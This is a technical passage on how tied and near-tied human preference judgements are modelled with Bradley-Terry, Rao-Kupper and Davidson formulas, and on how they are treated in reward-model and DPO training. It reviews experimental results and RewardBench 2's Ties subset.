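Random forced choices leave "big" and "large" with equal scores, but they shrink the score differences between outputs that really differ. Small differences shrink by about a quarter and large ones by about half a point. Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that this matters in practice because most differences are not large. In an earlier study, ten reward models were trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and their average score difference was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs.

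The theorem assumes that raters who would say "tie" flip a coin when forced to choose, which is questionable even within Rao and Kupper's own account. A rater whose reading, $\Delta + \varepsilon$, falls inside the threshold may instead follow her faint impression and pick A whenever the reading is above zero. That is the original Bradley-Terry rule, and the fit then has no error. For a pair with a true difference of 1 and ν = 3, 42% of raters say "tie". When forced to choose, 62% of them will pick the better output if they follow their faint impressions, compared with 50% if they flip coins. Developers could run the two-step procedure to find out whether raters follow their impressions or flip coins. About 75 forced choices by raters who had said "tie" on such pairs would distinguish the two rates at two standard errors.

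The bound on the shortfall also depends on Rao and Kupper's formula. If raters instead follow Davidson's model with ν = 1 and break ties at random, the share choosing A is $\sigma(\Delta/2)$. The fitted difference is then always half the true one, so the shortfall grows without limit as the true difference grows. This distortion is arguably milder, since doubling all the scores would undo it.

If raters break ties by the habit described earlier, choosing "large" 55% of the time, two equally good replies get different scores. With ν = 3, only half the raters are undecided between them, so "large" wins 52.5% of all comparisons and scores 0.10 higher.

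### One tie parameter for every pair and every rater

Adding a tie parameter does not let the standard models tell indifference from disagreement. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 raters pressed "tie" on one pair and nobody did on the other, but the two outputs in each pair have equal scores. At equal scores, the tie probability depends only on ν, which is the same for the whole dataset. The best fit therefore predicts 40% ties for each pair, although the observed rates were 80% and 0%.

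The same number also has to fit raters who use the tie button differently. Suppose half the raters follow Rao and Kupper's model with ν = 9 and call 80% of equal pairs tied, while the other half never say "tie". On equal pairs, a single ν of 2.33 reproduces their average tie rate of 40%. But at a score difference of 2, it predicts 19% ties and 76% wins for the better output, while the mixed group would produce 27% ties and 67% wins. Fitting the model to all the data would therefore distort the scores, the tie parameter or both.

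In Hasegawa and colleagues' juice tests, the "no preference" rates for identical samples correspond to a ν of about 1.6 for the Americans and 1.2 for the Japanese. The layout of the form also mattered in the potato chip tests. A fitted tie parameter therefore partly reflects the form and the raters' habits, so developers can't read it as the share of pairs that people find equally good.

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared ways of handling ties when ranking machine-learning methods by their results on many datasets. A "tie" meant a difference too small to matter. Davidson's model fitted significantly worse than three crude policies, which counted a tie as a win for both sides, as half a win for each, or not at all. The paper calls this unexpected. The comparison may have been uneven, because the crude policies remove ties from the data before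 the fit, leaving only two outcomes to predict, while Davidson's model also has to predict ties.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* tested both models on 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, of which 20.4% were ties. With one score for each of 129 chatbots and a single tie parameter, both models had errors above 10% on the ties. Giving each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter, the sum of a contribution from each chatbot, cut the errors by two orders of magnitude. Such a large improvement is less surprising given that the version used for ranking has 2,580 numbers for ties and the dataset has only 3,455 pairs of chatbots. The rankings from all 30 versions were highly correlated, and the treatment of ties affected them less than whether the model allowed the chatbots' performances to be correlated.

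Giving each pair its own parameter is impossible when every pair of outputs is new, as in reward modelling. A developer would need a parameter that the network computes from the text, or one that many comparisons share. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) let comparisons on the same topic share a parameter. They ask a language model how two texts, such as two cover letters, differ, and record which features it mentions and which text is stronger on each. A pair counts as undecided on any feature the model doesn't mention.

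Their model has two stages, one for whether the judge mentions the feature and one for which text wins. Davidson's formula can take the same form. The chance that a comparison has a winner is

$$P(\text{no tie}) = \frac{\cosh(\Delta/2)}{\cosh(\Delta/2) + \nu},$$

where cosh is a U-shaped function with its lowest value, 1, at zero. Given that there is a winner, it is A with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. Arnaudo and colleagues use Δ instead of Δ/2 in the first stage, give each feature its own version of ν, and add a term for the judge's habit of favouring one position. A judge who rarely mentions spelling will then not make all the letters look equally well spelled.

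### What a tie between two chatbots means

Users of a chatbot arena vote for ties for reasons that neither model includes. A user who asks for the capital of France gets the right answer from both chatbots and votes for a tie. Another asks for an obscure date, gets two wrong answers and also votes for a tie. In both cases the outputs are about equally good, but the first tie is almost no evidence of which chatbot is better in general.

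Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ties should change the ratings. They used three arena datasets with 24,000 to 106,000 votes, 30–40% of them ties, and four rating systems, including an online version of Bradley-Terry. These systems normally respond to a tie by moving the two chatbots' ratings closer together. The researchers took the votes in order, predicting each one from the current ratings before updating them. When they skipped the updates for ties, predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. The gains are small in absolute terms. On a dataset of search questions, for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

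In the same study, GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 user questions from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. They were not significantly more likely on the hardest questions, which suggests that two wrong answers are not the main reason for ties. But the study treats all ties alike, so it can't directly separate ties between wrong answers from other ties, and the questions GPT-4.1 rated as hard may not be the ones that chatbots get wrong.

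The chatbots' ratings, however, barely helped predict ties. Ties were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only in the tenth of votes where the two chatbots' ratings differed most. Tang and colleagues conclude that ties mostly reflect the question rather than equal ability.

A model with ties can also predict a weak relation between rating gap and tie rate, which weakens the evidence from rating gaps. On the scale used in chess, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a gap of 200 points gives a Δ of 1.15. If equally rated chatbots tie 37.5% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 34% ties at this gap, or 0.90 times as many, and Rao and Kupper's model predicts 28%, or 0.76 times as many. If the largest gaps in the data were about this size, the results would count against Rao and Kupper's model but roughly match Davidson's. Davidson's model can also explain why skipping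 ties helps. Under that model, wins and losses alone give the right score differences, while counting each tie as half a win shrinks them.

A tie is better evidence of equal scores for a reward model than for a chatbot arena. An arena gives each chatbot one rating for all questions, so a strong chatbot and a weak one can tie on an easy question. A reward model scores the replies themselves, so if both correctly name the capital of France, they should get equal scores. But a tie doesn't show whether both replies are good or both are bad, because models with ties use only the score difference, which can be the same for two excellent replies as for two terrible ones. To record that both are bad, the annotation form needs a separate question about quality.

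### Scales with more than three answers

"A, tie, B" is the shortest scale that includes indifference. Many rating forms use finer scales. For example, Meta's raters for Llama 3 could rate the better output as significantly, clearly, slightly or marginally better. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) extended the Bradley-Terry model to graded answers like these, with ties as a special case.

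Rao and Kupper's threshold extends naturally. The rater takes the same noisy reading, but more cut points divide the line into more answers. If $c_k$ is the lower limit of answer $k$, then

$$P(\text{answer } k \text{ or one more favourable to A}) = \sigma(\Delta - c_k)$$

Keep the cut points at ±1.10, which is ν = 3, and add another pair at ±2.20 to separate "slightly better" from "much better". The predicted answers are:

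| Answer | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 10% | 45% |
| A slightly better | 15% | 26% |
| Same | 50% | 25% |
| B slightly better | 15% | 3% |
| B much better | 10% | 1% |

If the developers merge the two grades of "better", they get Rao and Kupper's percentages with the same scores. With a single cut point at zero, the model is Bradley-Terry. On this account, a forced choice, a tie button and a five-point scale record the same reading in different amounts of detail, so developers could combine data from all three. This assumes that the form doesn't change how people judge, and the potato chip experiments give reason to doubt that. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested on split pairs also uses cut points.

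Davidson's model extends to more answers in a different way. With three answers, each step towards A multiplies the odds between neighbouring answers by $e^{\Delta/2}$, and with five answers, by $e^{\Delta/4}$. If the two extreme answers have equal baseline rates, the ratio of their probabilities is still $e^{\Delta}$, as Luce's axiom requires. Fitting this version amounts to scoring the answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and summing the scores for each output, just as fitting Davidson's original model counts a tie as half a win.

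In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues use the same five values but give no formula for each answer. They assume only that the average value equals the share of the population that prefers A, an assumption they call the wisdom of the crowd. For instance, if 80% prefer A, then 60% of raters might answer "better" and 40% "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

With ties, the assumption is again that people who answer "same" would split evenly if forced to choose. If they would instead follow a faint impression, the average is too close to 0.5. In the example with a true difference of 1 and ν = 3, the average would be 0.68, although 73% of raters would choose A if they had to.

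To make the assumption more realistic, Liu and colleagues suggest defining the answers numerically for raters. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population thinks A is better, and "same" would mean that the population splits evenly. A rater who much prefers short replies, but knows that half of all users want long ones, should then answer "same". Her answer is a forecast of other people's choices and doesn't show whether she is indifferent.

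## What to do with tied pairs in training

When a rater calls the "big" and "large" replies a tie, the developers must decide how to handle the pair in the loss. They can discard it, name a winner anyway, name a winner but require only a small margin, train towards a soft label of 0.5, or use a likelihood that includes ties. They face the same decision for near-ties, where a rater named a winner but had little reason to.

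### How common near-ties are

Estimates of how many pairs are tied depend heavily on who decides what counts as a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite score differences from −0.6 to 2.94 across ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF. That range is too wide for counting ties, since a difference of 2.94 means a predicted preference of 95%. Their individual examples are more convincing. In one, a user wants to buy a suit and doesn't know where to start. One reply asks about his price range and the other about his measurements. The average score difference between the replies is 0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across the ten reward models.

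Liu, Ge and Zhu also asked two language models whether the replies in each pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B called 847 tied (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 72B called 3,553 tied (about 2%). People seem to call ties more often. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports that in MultiPref, the dataset whose raters could choose a tie, most raters did so on 1,274 of 10,461 pairs (12%). The two datasets contain different replies, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a developer who relies on a language model to find ties may miss many of them.

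### The loss on one tied pair

Let Δ be the score of A minus the score of B. The table gives each treatment's loss on a tied pair and the slope of that loss with respect to Δ. Training raises Δ when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive.

| Treatment | Loss | Slope at Δ = 0 | Slope at Δ = 1 | Loss is lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | none | 0 | 0 | no particular Δ |
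| Name A the winner | $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$ | −0.50 | −0.27 | Δ → ∞ |
| Name A the winner, margin 1 | $\log(1 + e^{1-\Delta})$ | −0.73 | −0.50 | Δ → ∞ |
| Soft label of 0.5 | $\tfrac12\log(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + \tfrac12\log(1 + e^{\Delta})$ | 0 | 0.23 | Δ = 0 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | $-\log P(A \sim B)$ | 0 | 0.37 | Δ = 0 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | $-\log P(A \sim B)$ | 0 | 0.12 | Δ = 0 |

A margin can distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, but it can't train a model to give tied outputs equal scores. A smaller margin pushes the scores apart less strongly, but a margin of zero gives the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which treats one output as the winner and still pushes equal scores apart with a slope of 0.50.

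The last three treatments all pull the scores together, and for the same reason. A soft label of 0.5 averages the loss for a win by A and the loss for a win by B. The formulas with ties have the same structure. Under Rao and Kupper's model,

$$-\log P(A \sim B) = -\log P(A \succ B) - \log P(B \succ A) - \log(\nu^2 - 1),$$

and under Davidson's,

$$-\log P(A \sim B) = -\tfrac12 \log P(A \succ B) - \tfrac12 \log P(B \succ A) - \log 2\nu.$$

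The last term in each formula is constant as long as ν is fixed. A tie therefore affects the scores in the same way as one win for A and one for B, each counted at full weight in Rao and Kupper's model and at half weight in Davidson's. Swapping A and B leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss is convex, so its minimum must be at Δ = 0. Plain Bradley-Terry never predicts a tie, but it can therefore be trained to score two outputs equally using only a soft label.

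Ties correct large false score differences well but small ones slowly, because the slope of the soft-label loss is only about Δ/4 when Δ is close to zero. At a false difference of 0.2 the slope is 0.05, so it takes ten such ties to balance one pair with a named winner and equal scores.

### Random winners add noise

If the developers flip a coin to name a winner, the slope averages $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12$, as with the coin-flip labels discussed earlier. This is the same as for the soft label, so with unlimited data the two treatments give the same scores. But each coin flip gives a slope exactly ½ above or below the average, whatever Δ is, while the soft label gives the average every time.

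Suppose 500 tied pairs differ only in "big" and "large", and a coin flip decides each label. When the scores are equal, the net push from these labels has a standard deviation of $\tfrac12\sqrt{500}$, or about 11, which equals the push from 22 labels that all favor the same word. With soft labels of $\tfrac12$, the net push is zero. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes the same problem in DPO, where near-tied pairs weaken the signal relative to the noise and pull the language model in conflicting directions.

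If raters break ties by habit, their choices also won't average to an even split, and the model will learn the habit. A soft label prevents this only if the rating form lets raters record a tie.

Discarding ties avoids the noise but throws away evidence that the outputs are close. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies, 12 prefer A, 8 prefer B and 80 call it a tie. The treatments give different score differences:

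| Treatment of the 80 ties | Fitted Δ |
|---|---|
| Discard | 0.41 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν fixed at 3 | 0.09 |
| Davidson, ν fixed at 1 | 0.16 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν fitted to these votes | 0.22 |
| Davidson, ν fitted to these votes | 0.41 |

With only 20 named winners, even 0.41 is less than one standard error from zero, but a reward model trained on these comparisons would still prefer A. The bottom rows show that a likelihood with ties doesn't guarantee nearly equal scores. If the tie parameter is free to rise, it can account for all 80 ties. Davidson's model then takes the score difference from the 12 wins and 8 losses alone, as if the ties had been discarded. In a real dataset many pairs share one tie parameter, so the score difference for a pair with unusually many ties will fall somewhere between zero and the difference without ties.

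### What developers have done

Soft labels predate reward models for chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and games. If a person judged two clips equally good, the training target was 0.5 for each. If the person couldn't compare them, the researchers excluded the pair. This separated indifference from incomparability, at least as far as raters could tell them apart. OpenAI also used soft labels of 0.5 for ties when training the reward model for WebGPT (2021), which answered questions using web searches.

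For Llama 2, Meta set the margin to zero for pairs with the lowest grade, "negligibly better" or unsure, so the loss still rewarded widening the score gap in favor of the reply raters had picked. For Llama 3, Chen and colleagues report that Meta trained with DPO on pairs whose winner was "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs of similar replies. The developers of Qwen2 avoided most near-ties by sampling several replies to each prompt and pairing the one their reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

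The recent paper *When Data is the Algorithm* recommends removing every pair in which the rejected reply scores at least as high as the chosen one, which removes exact ties along with contradictory labels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses only comparisons with a winner and requires the chosen reply to lead by a larger margin when the rater stated a stronger preference.

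The margins alone had a modest effect. The researchers trained two sizes of Llama on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and used a reward model to compare the results with plain DPO. The 1-billion-parameter model won 50.5% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 50.6% on another, no better than chance. The 8-billion-parameter model won 58.1% and 54.8%. The researchers' best method reached 68.0% and 65.3%, but it also adjusted for reply length and differences between prompts.

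### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues compared discarding tied pairs, labeling one output in each pair the winner, and training with each of the two likelihoods that allow ties. In their first task, a language model produced 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations of each sentence formed a clear pair, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They did the same for French on a smaller scale.

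Their third task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which contained pairs with a human-chosen winner but no ties. To create ties, they trained a language model with DPO on the whole dataset and used it to compute the score difference for each pair. For each post, they counted the pair with the smallest difference as tied. This produced about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data.

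They trained plain DPO once on the clear pairs and once on all pairs. In the second case, the tied pairs kept a winner, which for translations was the one with the slightly higher BLEURT score. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO used all pairs and treated the tied ones as ties, with ν fixed at 3 and 1. The researchers repeated each method with several values of β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. The table gives the best result for each method, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model in brackets. (It leaves out one run of plain DPO on Chinese that scored 67.7 by writing translations three times too long.)

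| Task and measure | Plain DPO, clear pairs only | Plain DPO, all pairs | Rao-Kupper, all pairs | Davidson, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, BLEURT | 67.1 (29) | 66.6 (18) | 67.1 (12) | 67.1 (13) |
| French to English, BLEURT | 76.5 (11) | 76.4 (9) | 76.6 (13) | 76.6 (10) |
| Summaries, win rate against human ones | 71.5% (57) | 69.5% (71) | 68.0% (12) | 71.5% (54) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that tied pairs harm plain DPO when one output is labeled the winner, but that DPO variants with a tie likelihood can use the same pairs without losing performance. The Chinese results support this best. Training on the clear pairs raised BLEURT from 61.6 to 67.1, and adding tied pairs with labeled winners reduced that gain by half a point. The variants with a tie likelihood kept the whole gain when trained with the ties and moved less than half as far from the reference model.

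The results on the other two tasks are less clear. On French translation, the methods differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The Rao-Kupper run with the highest BLEURT score also produced translations 20% longer than the references, and it did worse than plain DPO on two other metrics. On summaries, a judge model compared 256 outputs with human-written ones, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to rank the best runs. Rao-Kupper's best result there was lower than plain DPO's with the tied pairs included.

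The benefit for summaries appears when the language model stays near the reference model. At a divergence of about 12, both versions with ties won 68% of comparisons. Plain DPO on clear pairs won 64% at a divergence of 10, and plain DPO on all pairs won 57% at a divergence of 17. These results are consistent with ties acting as a restraint. DPO starts with Δ = 0 for every pair, where the loss for a tie has zero gradient, so a tie has no effect until other pairs have changed the language model. The tie then pulls the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities back towards its value in the reference model.

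To check that the tied summaries were close in quality, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained plain DPO again. The win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%, a change well within the noise, so the winner labels in those pairs evidently carried little useful information.

### Scores on new tied pairs

A lower loss on the training pairs wouldn't matter much if the scores of new equivalent outputs still came out far apart. Chen and colleagues therefore built 3,980 new clear pairs and 3,980 new tied pairs from Chinese sentences that they had not used in training. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the score differences at β = 0.1:

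| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, all pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, all pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, all pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The mean difference for tied pairs is near zero in every row, but large differences in opposite directions cancel in a mean, so the standard deviation is the better measure of indifference. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, plain DPO trained only on clear pairs gave about four in five tied pairs a difference of more than 3 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference above 95%. Discarding ties therefore left the language model with strong preferences between translations that the metric rated almost equally.

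Some of the improvement in the other rows comes only from score differences shrinking overall. Dividing the mean difference on clear pairs by the standard deviation on tied pairs removes this effect of scale. The ratio is 0.6 for plain DPO trained on clear pairs and 0.5 when tied pairs are added with one output labelled the winner, so adding them shrank every score difference without making ties easier to recognise. The ratio is 2.2 for Rao-Kupper and 2.3 for Davidson, which both learned to separate ties from clear pairs.

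The researchers also used the score differences to classify each new pair as a win or a tie. At β = 0.1, the Rao-Kupper rule classified 60% of pairs correctly after plain DPO on clear pairs, 67% after plain DPO on all pairs, and 73% after Rao-Kupper training. With Rao-Kupper training at β = 0.5, accuracy fell to 64%, although the translations were slightly better than at β = 0.1. The setting that best recognises ties may therefore not produce the best text.

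### The Davidson runs are also a test of soft labels

Chen and colleagues didn't include soft labels among their methods, but their Davidson runs are equivalent to them. At ν = 1, where Davidson's model amounts to two Bradley-Terry raters at half the score difference, the probabilities are

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta/2)^2, \qquad P(A \sim B) = 2\,\sigma(\Delta/2)\,\sigma(-\Delta/2)$$

Taking negative logarithms gives the losses:

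$$-\log P(A \succ B) = 2 \times \big[-\log \sigma(\Delta/2)\big]$$

$$-\log P(A \sim B) = 2 \times \big[-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\Delta/2) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\Delta/2)\big] - \log 2$$

The square brackets contain the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for a winner and the soft-label loss for a tie, both at half the score difference. In DPO, the score difference is β times a difference of log-probability ratios, so halving it is the same as halving β. Davidson's version of DPO at β = 1 therefore has the same loss as plain DPO with soft labels at β = 0.5, apart from a factor of 2 and a constant. The factor should barely affect training in these experiments because they use RMSProp, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients.

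Plain DPO with soft labels should therefore have matched the Davidson results at half the value of β. The damage in the second column came from naming winners for tied pairs, which developers can avoid while keeping the Bradley-Terry model. Soft labels are the simpler choice if developers need only the scores. A tie likelihood can still be useful if they need to predict how often raters will call a tie, or if a different value of ν fits the raters better.

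### Ties labelled by language models

Liu, Ge and Zhu tested Rao and Kupper's likelihood on chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, with Llama 3 and Qwen2 labelling the ties. They mixed these ties with other pairs in varying proportions and compared a language model trained with the tie likelihood against one trained with plain DPO. Each labelling model judged only models trained on the other's labels. The tie-likelihood model's win rate rose with the share of ties and was clearly above 50% when the data contained only ties. With Llama as the labeller and Qwen as the judge, it was above 50% whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. The results were slightly weaker with the roles reversed.

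A language model trained only on ties should stay unchanged, because at the start of DPO every score difference is zero and so is the slope of the tie loss. The result for ties alone is therefore, in effect, a comparison between the reference model and a copy that plain DPO had trained to prefer one of two replies that the labeller considered equal. The judges preferred the reference model. This is good evidence that arbitrary winners do harm, but it does not show what a language model learns from ties.

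Liu, Ge and Zhu also tried to undo the shrinkage that their theorem predicts when indifferent raters have to pick a winner at random. On ordinary HH-RLHF data without ties, their correction raised the accuracy of a very small language model from 53% to 60%, and a larger model trained with it won 54% to 56% of decided comparisons with plain DPO. Removing the shrinkage can't have raised the accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, and by their theorem random forced choices never reverse that order.

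The correction also seems to work in the wrong direction. As described, the training procedure enlarges the score difference before putting it into the loss, so the model needs a smaller difference to fit the same labels. With ν = 3, a true difference of 1 already shrinks to 0.77 in an ordinary fit, and with this procedure it would shrink to 0.58. To recover the true difference, the procedure would have to reduce the score difference before putting it into the loss. The gains probably came from some other effect on training.

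Two further studies report gains from ties, though again people did not record the ties. *TODO: Enhancing LLM Alignment with Ternary Preferences* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a tie likelihood like Rao and Kupper's to DPO. In tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this method predicted preferences better than plain DPO and scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses a five-point scale, which is a form of soft label. It reports that finer labels improved reward models on both familiar and new kinds of data, and that including a certain share of tied pairs also helped.

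When a metric or a model defines the ties, its systematic errors carry over into training. If BLEURT misses a serious mistranslation, it can score a good and a bad translation equally, and training on that pair as a tie will teach the language model to treat the two as equally good. The test can't detect this error, because BLEURT scores also determined which of the new pairs were ties. A low standard deviation on those pairs shows that the language model learned to reproduce BLEURT's ties, which may differ from the ties a reader would choose.

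### Finding ties during training

Most datasets don't mark their ties, so Cho and colleagues try to infer them while DPO is running. Their method compares each recorded winner with the current score difference, measured against a running average. If the score difference agrees with the label, most of the weight goes to the ordinary loss. If it strongly contradicts the label, more of the weight goes to the loss with winner and loser exchanged. Pairs near the running average get extra weight on a tie loss:

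$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = \log\left(1 + e^{|\Delta|}\right)$$

This is the ordinary loss with the lower-scored output labeled as the winner. Its slope is 0.73 at Δ = 1 and is still about 0.50 when Δ is barely positive, where the slope of the soft-label loss is almost zero. Such a loss could close the small false gaps that soft labels leave between known ties, but when ties are inferred from the scores, it could also erase small real differences.

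To test the method, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with pairs whose replies had equal scores. With a reward model as the judge, the method's win rate against plain DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% without the added ties to 68.5% when they made up 30% of the data. This 2026 result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that tied pairs harm plain DPO when one reply is labeled the winner, but it isn't a replication, because the method uses neither Rao and Kupper's likelihood nor Davidson's.

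The tie loss probably accounts for little of the gain. When the researchers applied a model trained on the original data to the new mixture, the tie loss had an average weight of 0.094 on the added ties and 0.084 on the other pairs. The weight on the reversed label differed more, at 0.194 and 0.127. In a separate test on ordinary data, removing the tie loss lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversed loss lowered it to 51.6%. For a pair of equal replies, giving some weight to each direction moves the training target towards a soft label.

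Cho and colleagues also looked at human ties in MultiPref. The average weight on the tie loss was 0.081 for pairs on which raters agreed, 0.090 for pairs on which they were divided, and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called tied. The order is right, but the differences are small, and the method partly treats divided pairs as ties. Asking raters would identify ties more reliably. None of these DPO experiments used human-recorded ties for training, although MultiPref has enough of them for a first comparison of using soft labels with discarding them.

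## How trained reward models score equivalent answers

Most reward models are trained on data without ties, because the usual datasets record only winners. To find out whether such a model treats two answers as equal, an evaluator needs answers known to be equally good. Some researchers get them by asking questions with several right answers, and others by rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

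### Questions with several right answers

The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 102 prompts, including "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote the prompts with some help from language models and checked the answers by hand. A reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both clearly above "brown".

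The Ties score is a weighted combination of two tests:

1. Every right answer scores above every wrong answer.
2. The gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers, from the highest-scored to the lowest.

The second test is included because later training should push the model towards right answers more strongly than towards one particular right answer. The invented scores below show how the tests work, with the gap measured from the lowest-scoring right answer to the highest-scoring wrong one.

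| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Pink (wrong) | Spread | Gap | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | pass | pass |
| Model 2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | pass | fail |
| Model 3 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | −0.3 | fail | fail |
| Model 4 | 40 | 38 | 31 | 15 | 2 | 9 | 16 | pass | pass |

Model 2 ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but the difference between its scores for red and violet is eight times the difference between its scores for violet and brown. Model 4's scores are Model 1's multiplied by ten, and both models pass. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Model 1 predicts that 71% of raters prefer red to violet, and Model 4 predicts 99.99%. The metric requires a spread that is small relative to the gap, not equal scores. This avoids penalising a reward model for using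 a wide scale, but a model can pass even if its scores imply strong preferences between colours.

The second test also gets harder with more right answers. If the scores of right answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.1 for two answers and 2.7 for seven.

### What the Ties scores depend on

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models, whose Ties scores range from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork had the best average over all six subsets and scored 81.2 on Ties. Ties counts for only a sixth of the average, so raising a model's Ties score from 50 to 90 adds less than 7 points to its average.

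Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, varying the starting language model and the preference data. One dataset, Tulu, has 270,000 pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other, Skywork, has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. For each combination of starting model and dataset, the table gives the Ties score of the reward model with the best average.

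| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, after instruction tuning | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 8B, after DPO | 49.1 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Tulu 70B, after instruction tuning | 73.1 | not listed | 83.1 |
| Llama 70B Instruct | not listed | not listed | 88.3 |

With only 102 prompts, a score near 60 has a standard error of about 5 points, so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The larger ones are less likely to be. On the combined data, the two 70-billion-parameter models beat their smaller counterparts by 12 and 22 points. Instruction tuning of the starting model also matters. Reward models built on the Instruct versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B scored 76.4 and 87.6, compared with 54.1 and 71.1 for those built on the versions without instruction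 tuning.

Combining the datasets gave the best Ties score for every starting model the researchers tried it with. This is consistent with random labels on similar pairs partly canceling out, as in the earlier example with 500 pairs. But the second dataset also adds new kinds of prompts, and averaging over 30% more labels can't by itself explain Qwen's jump from 62.4 to 87.6.

The Ties score also depends on the training settings. In one series of runs on the Tulu data, it rose from 51.7 after one pass through the data to 58.2 after three. With a learning rate about seven times as high, it fell from 40.3 to 31.1. The decline may come from fitting arbitrary winners too closely, since each extra pass rewards the model for widening the score gap in pairs with a single label. But scores on most other subsets also fell, so the high learning rate evidently harmed the model more generally.

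Even so, the best of these reward models reached 88.3 without tie labels or a tie parameter. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore doesn't prevent a reward model from scoring right answers close together, at least relative to wrong ones.

Small reward models can score far lower. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports Ties scores of 4.1 to 12.5 for reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, across four training methods. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which collects results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as a whole as not saturated, meaning it still separates current models.

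The benefit of a high Ties score is less clear. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies on tasks such as mathematics and coding, the average RewardBench 2 score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. Ties predicted them less well than most other subsets did. The researchers note that none of those tasks tests the skill that Ties measures. As with best-of-500, preferring one right answer to another also does not worsen the results here.

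### A perfect ranking with unequal scores

RewardBench 2's other subsets, like most tests of reward models, assume that one answer is best. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption hides a common fault they call oversensitivity, which is giving different scores to equally good answers. They had two well-known reward models score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One of them, Skywork V1, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

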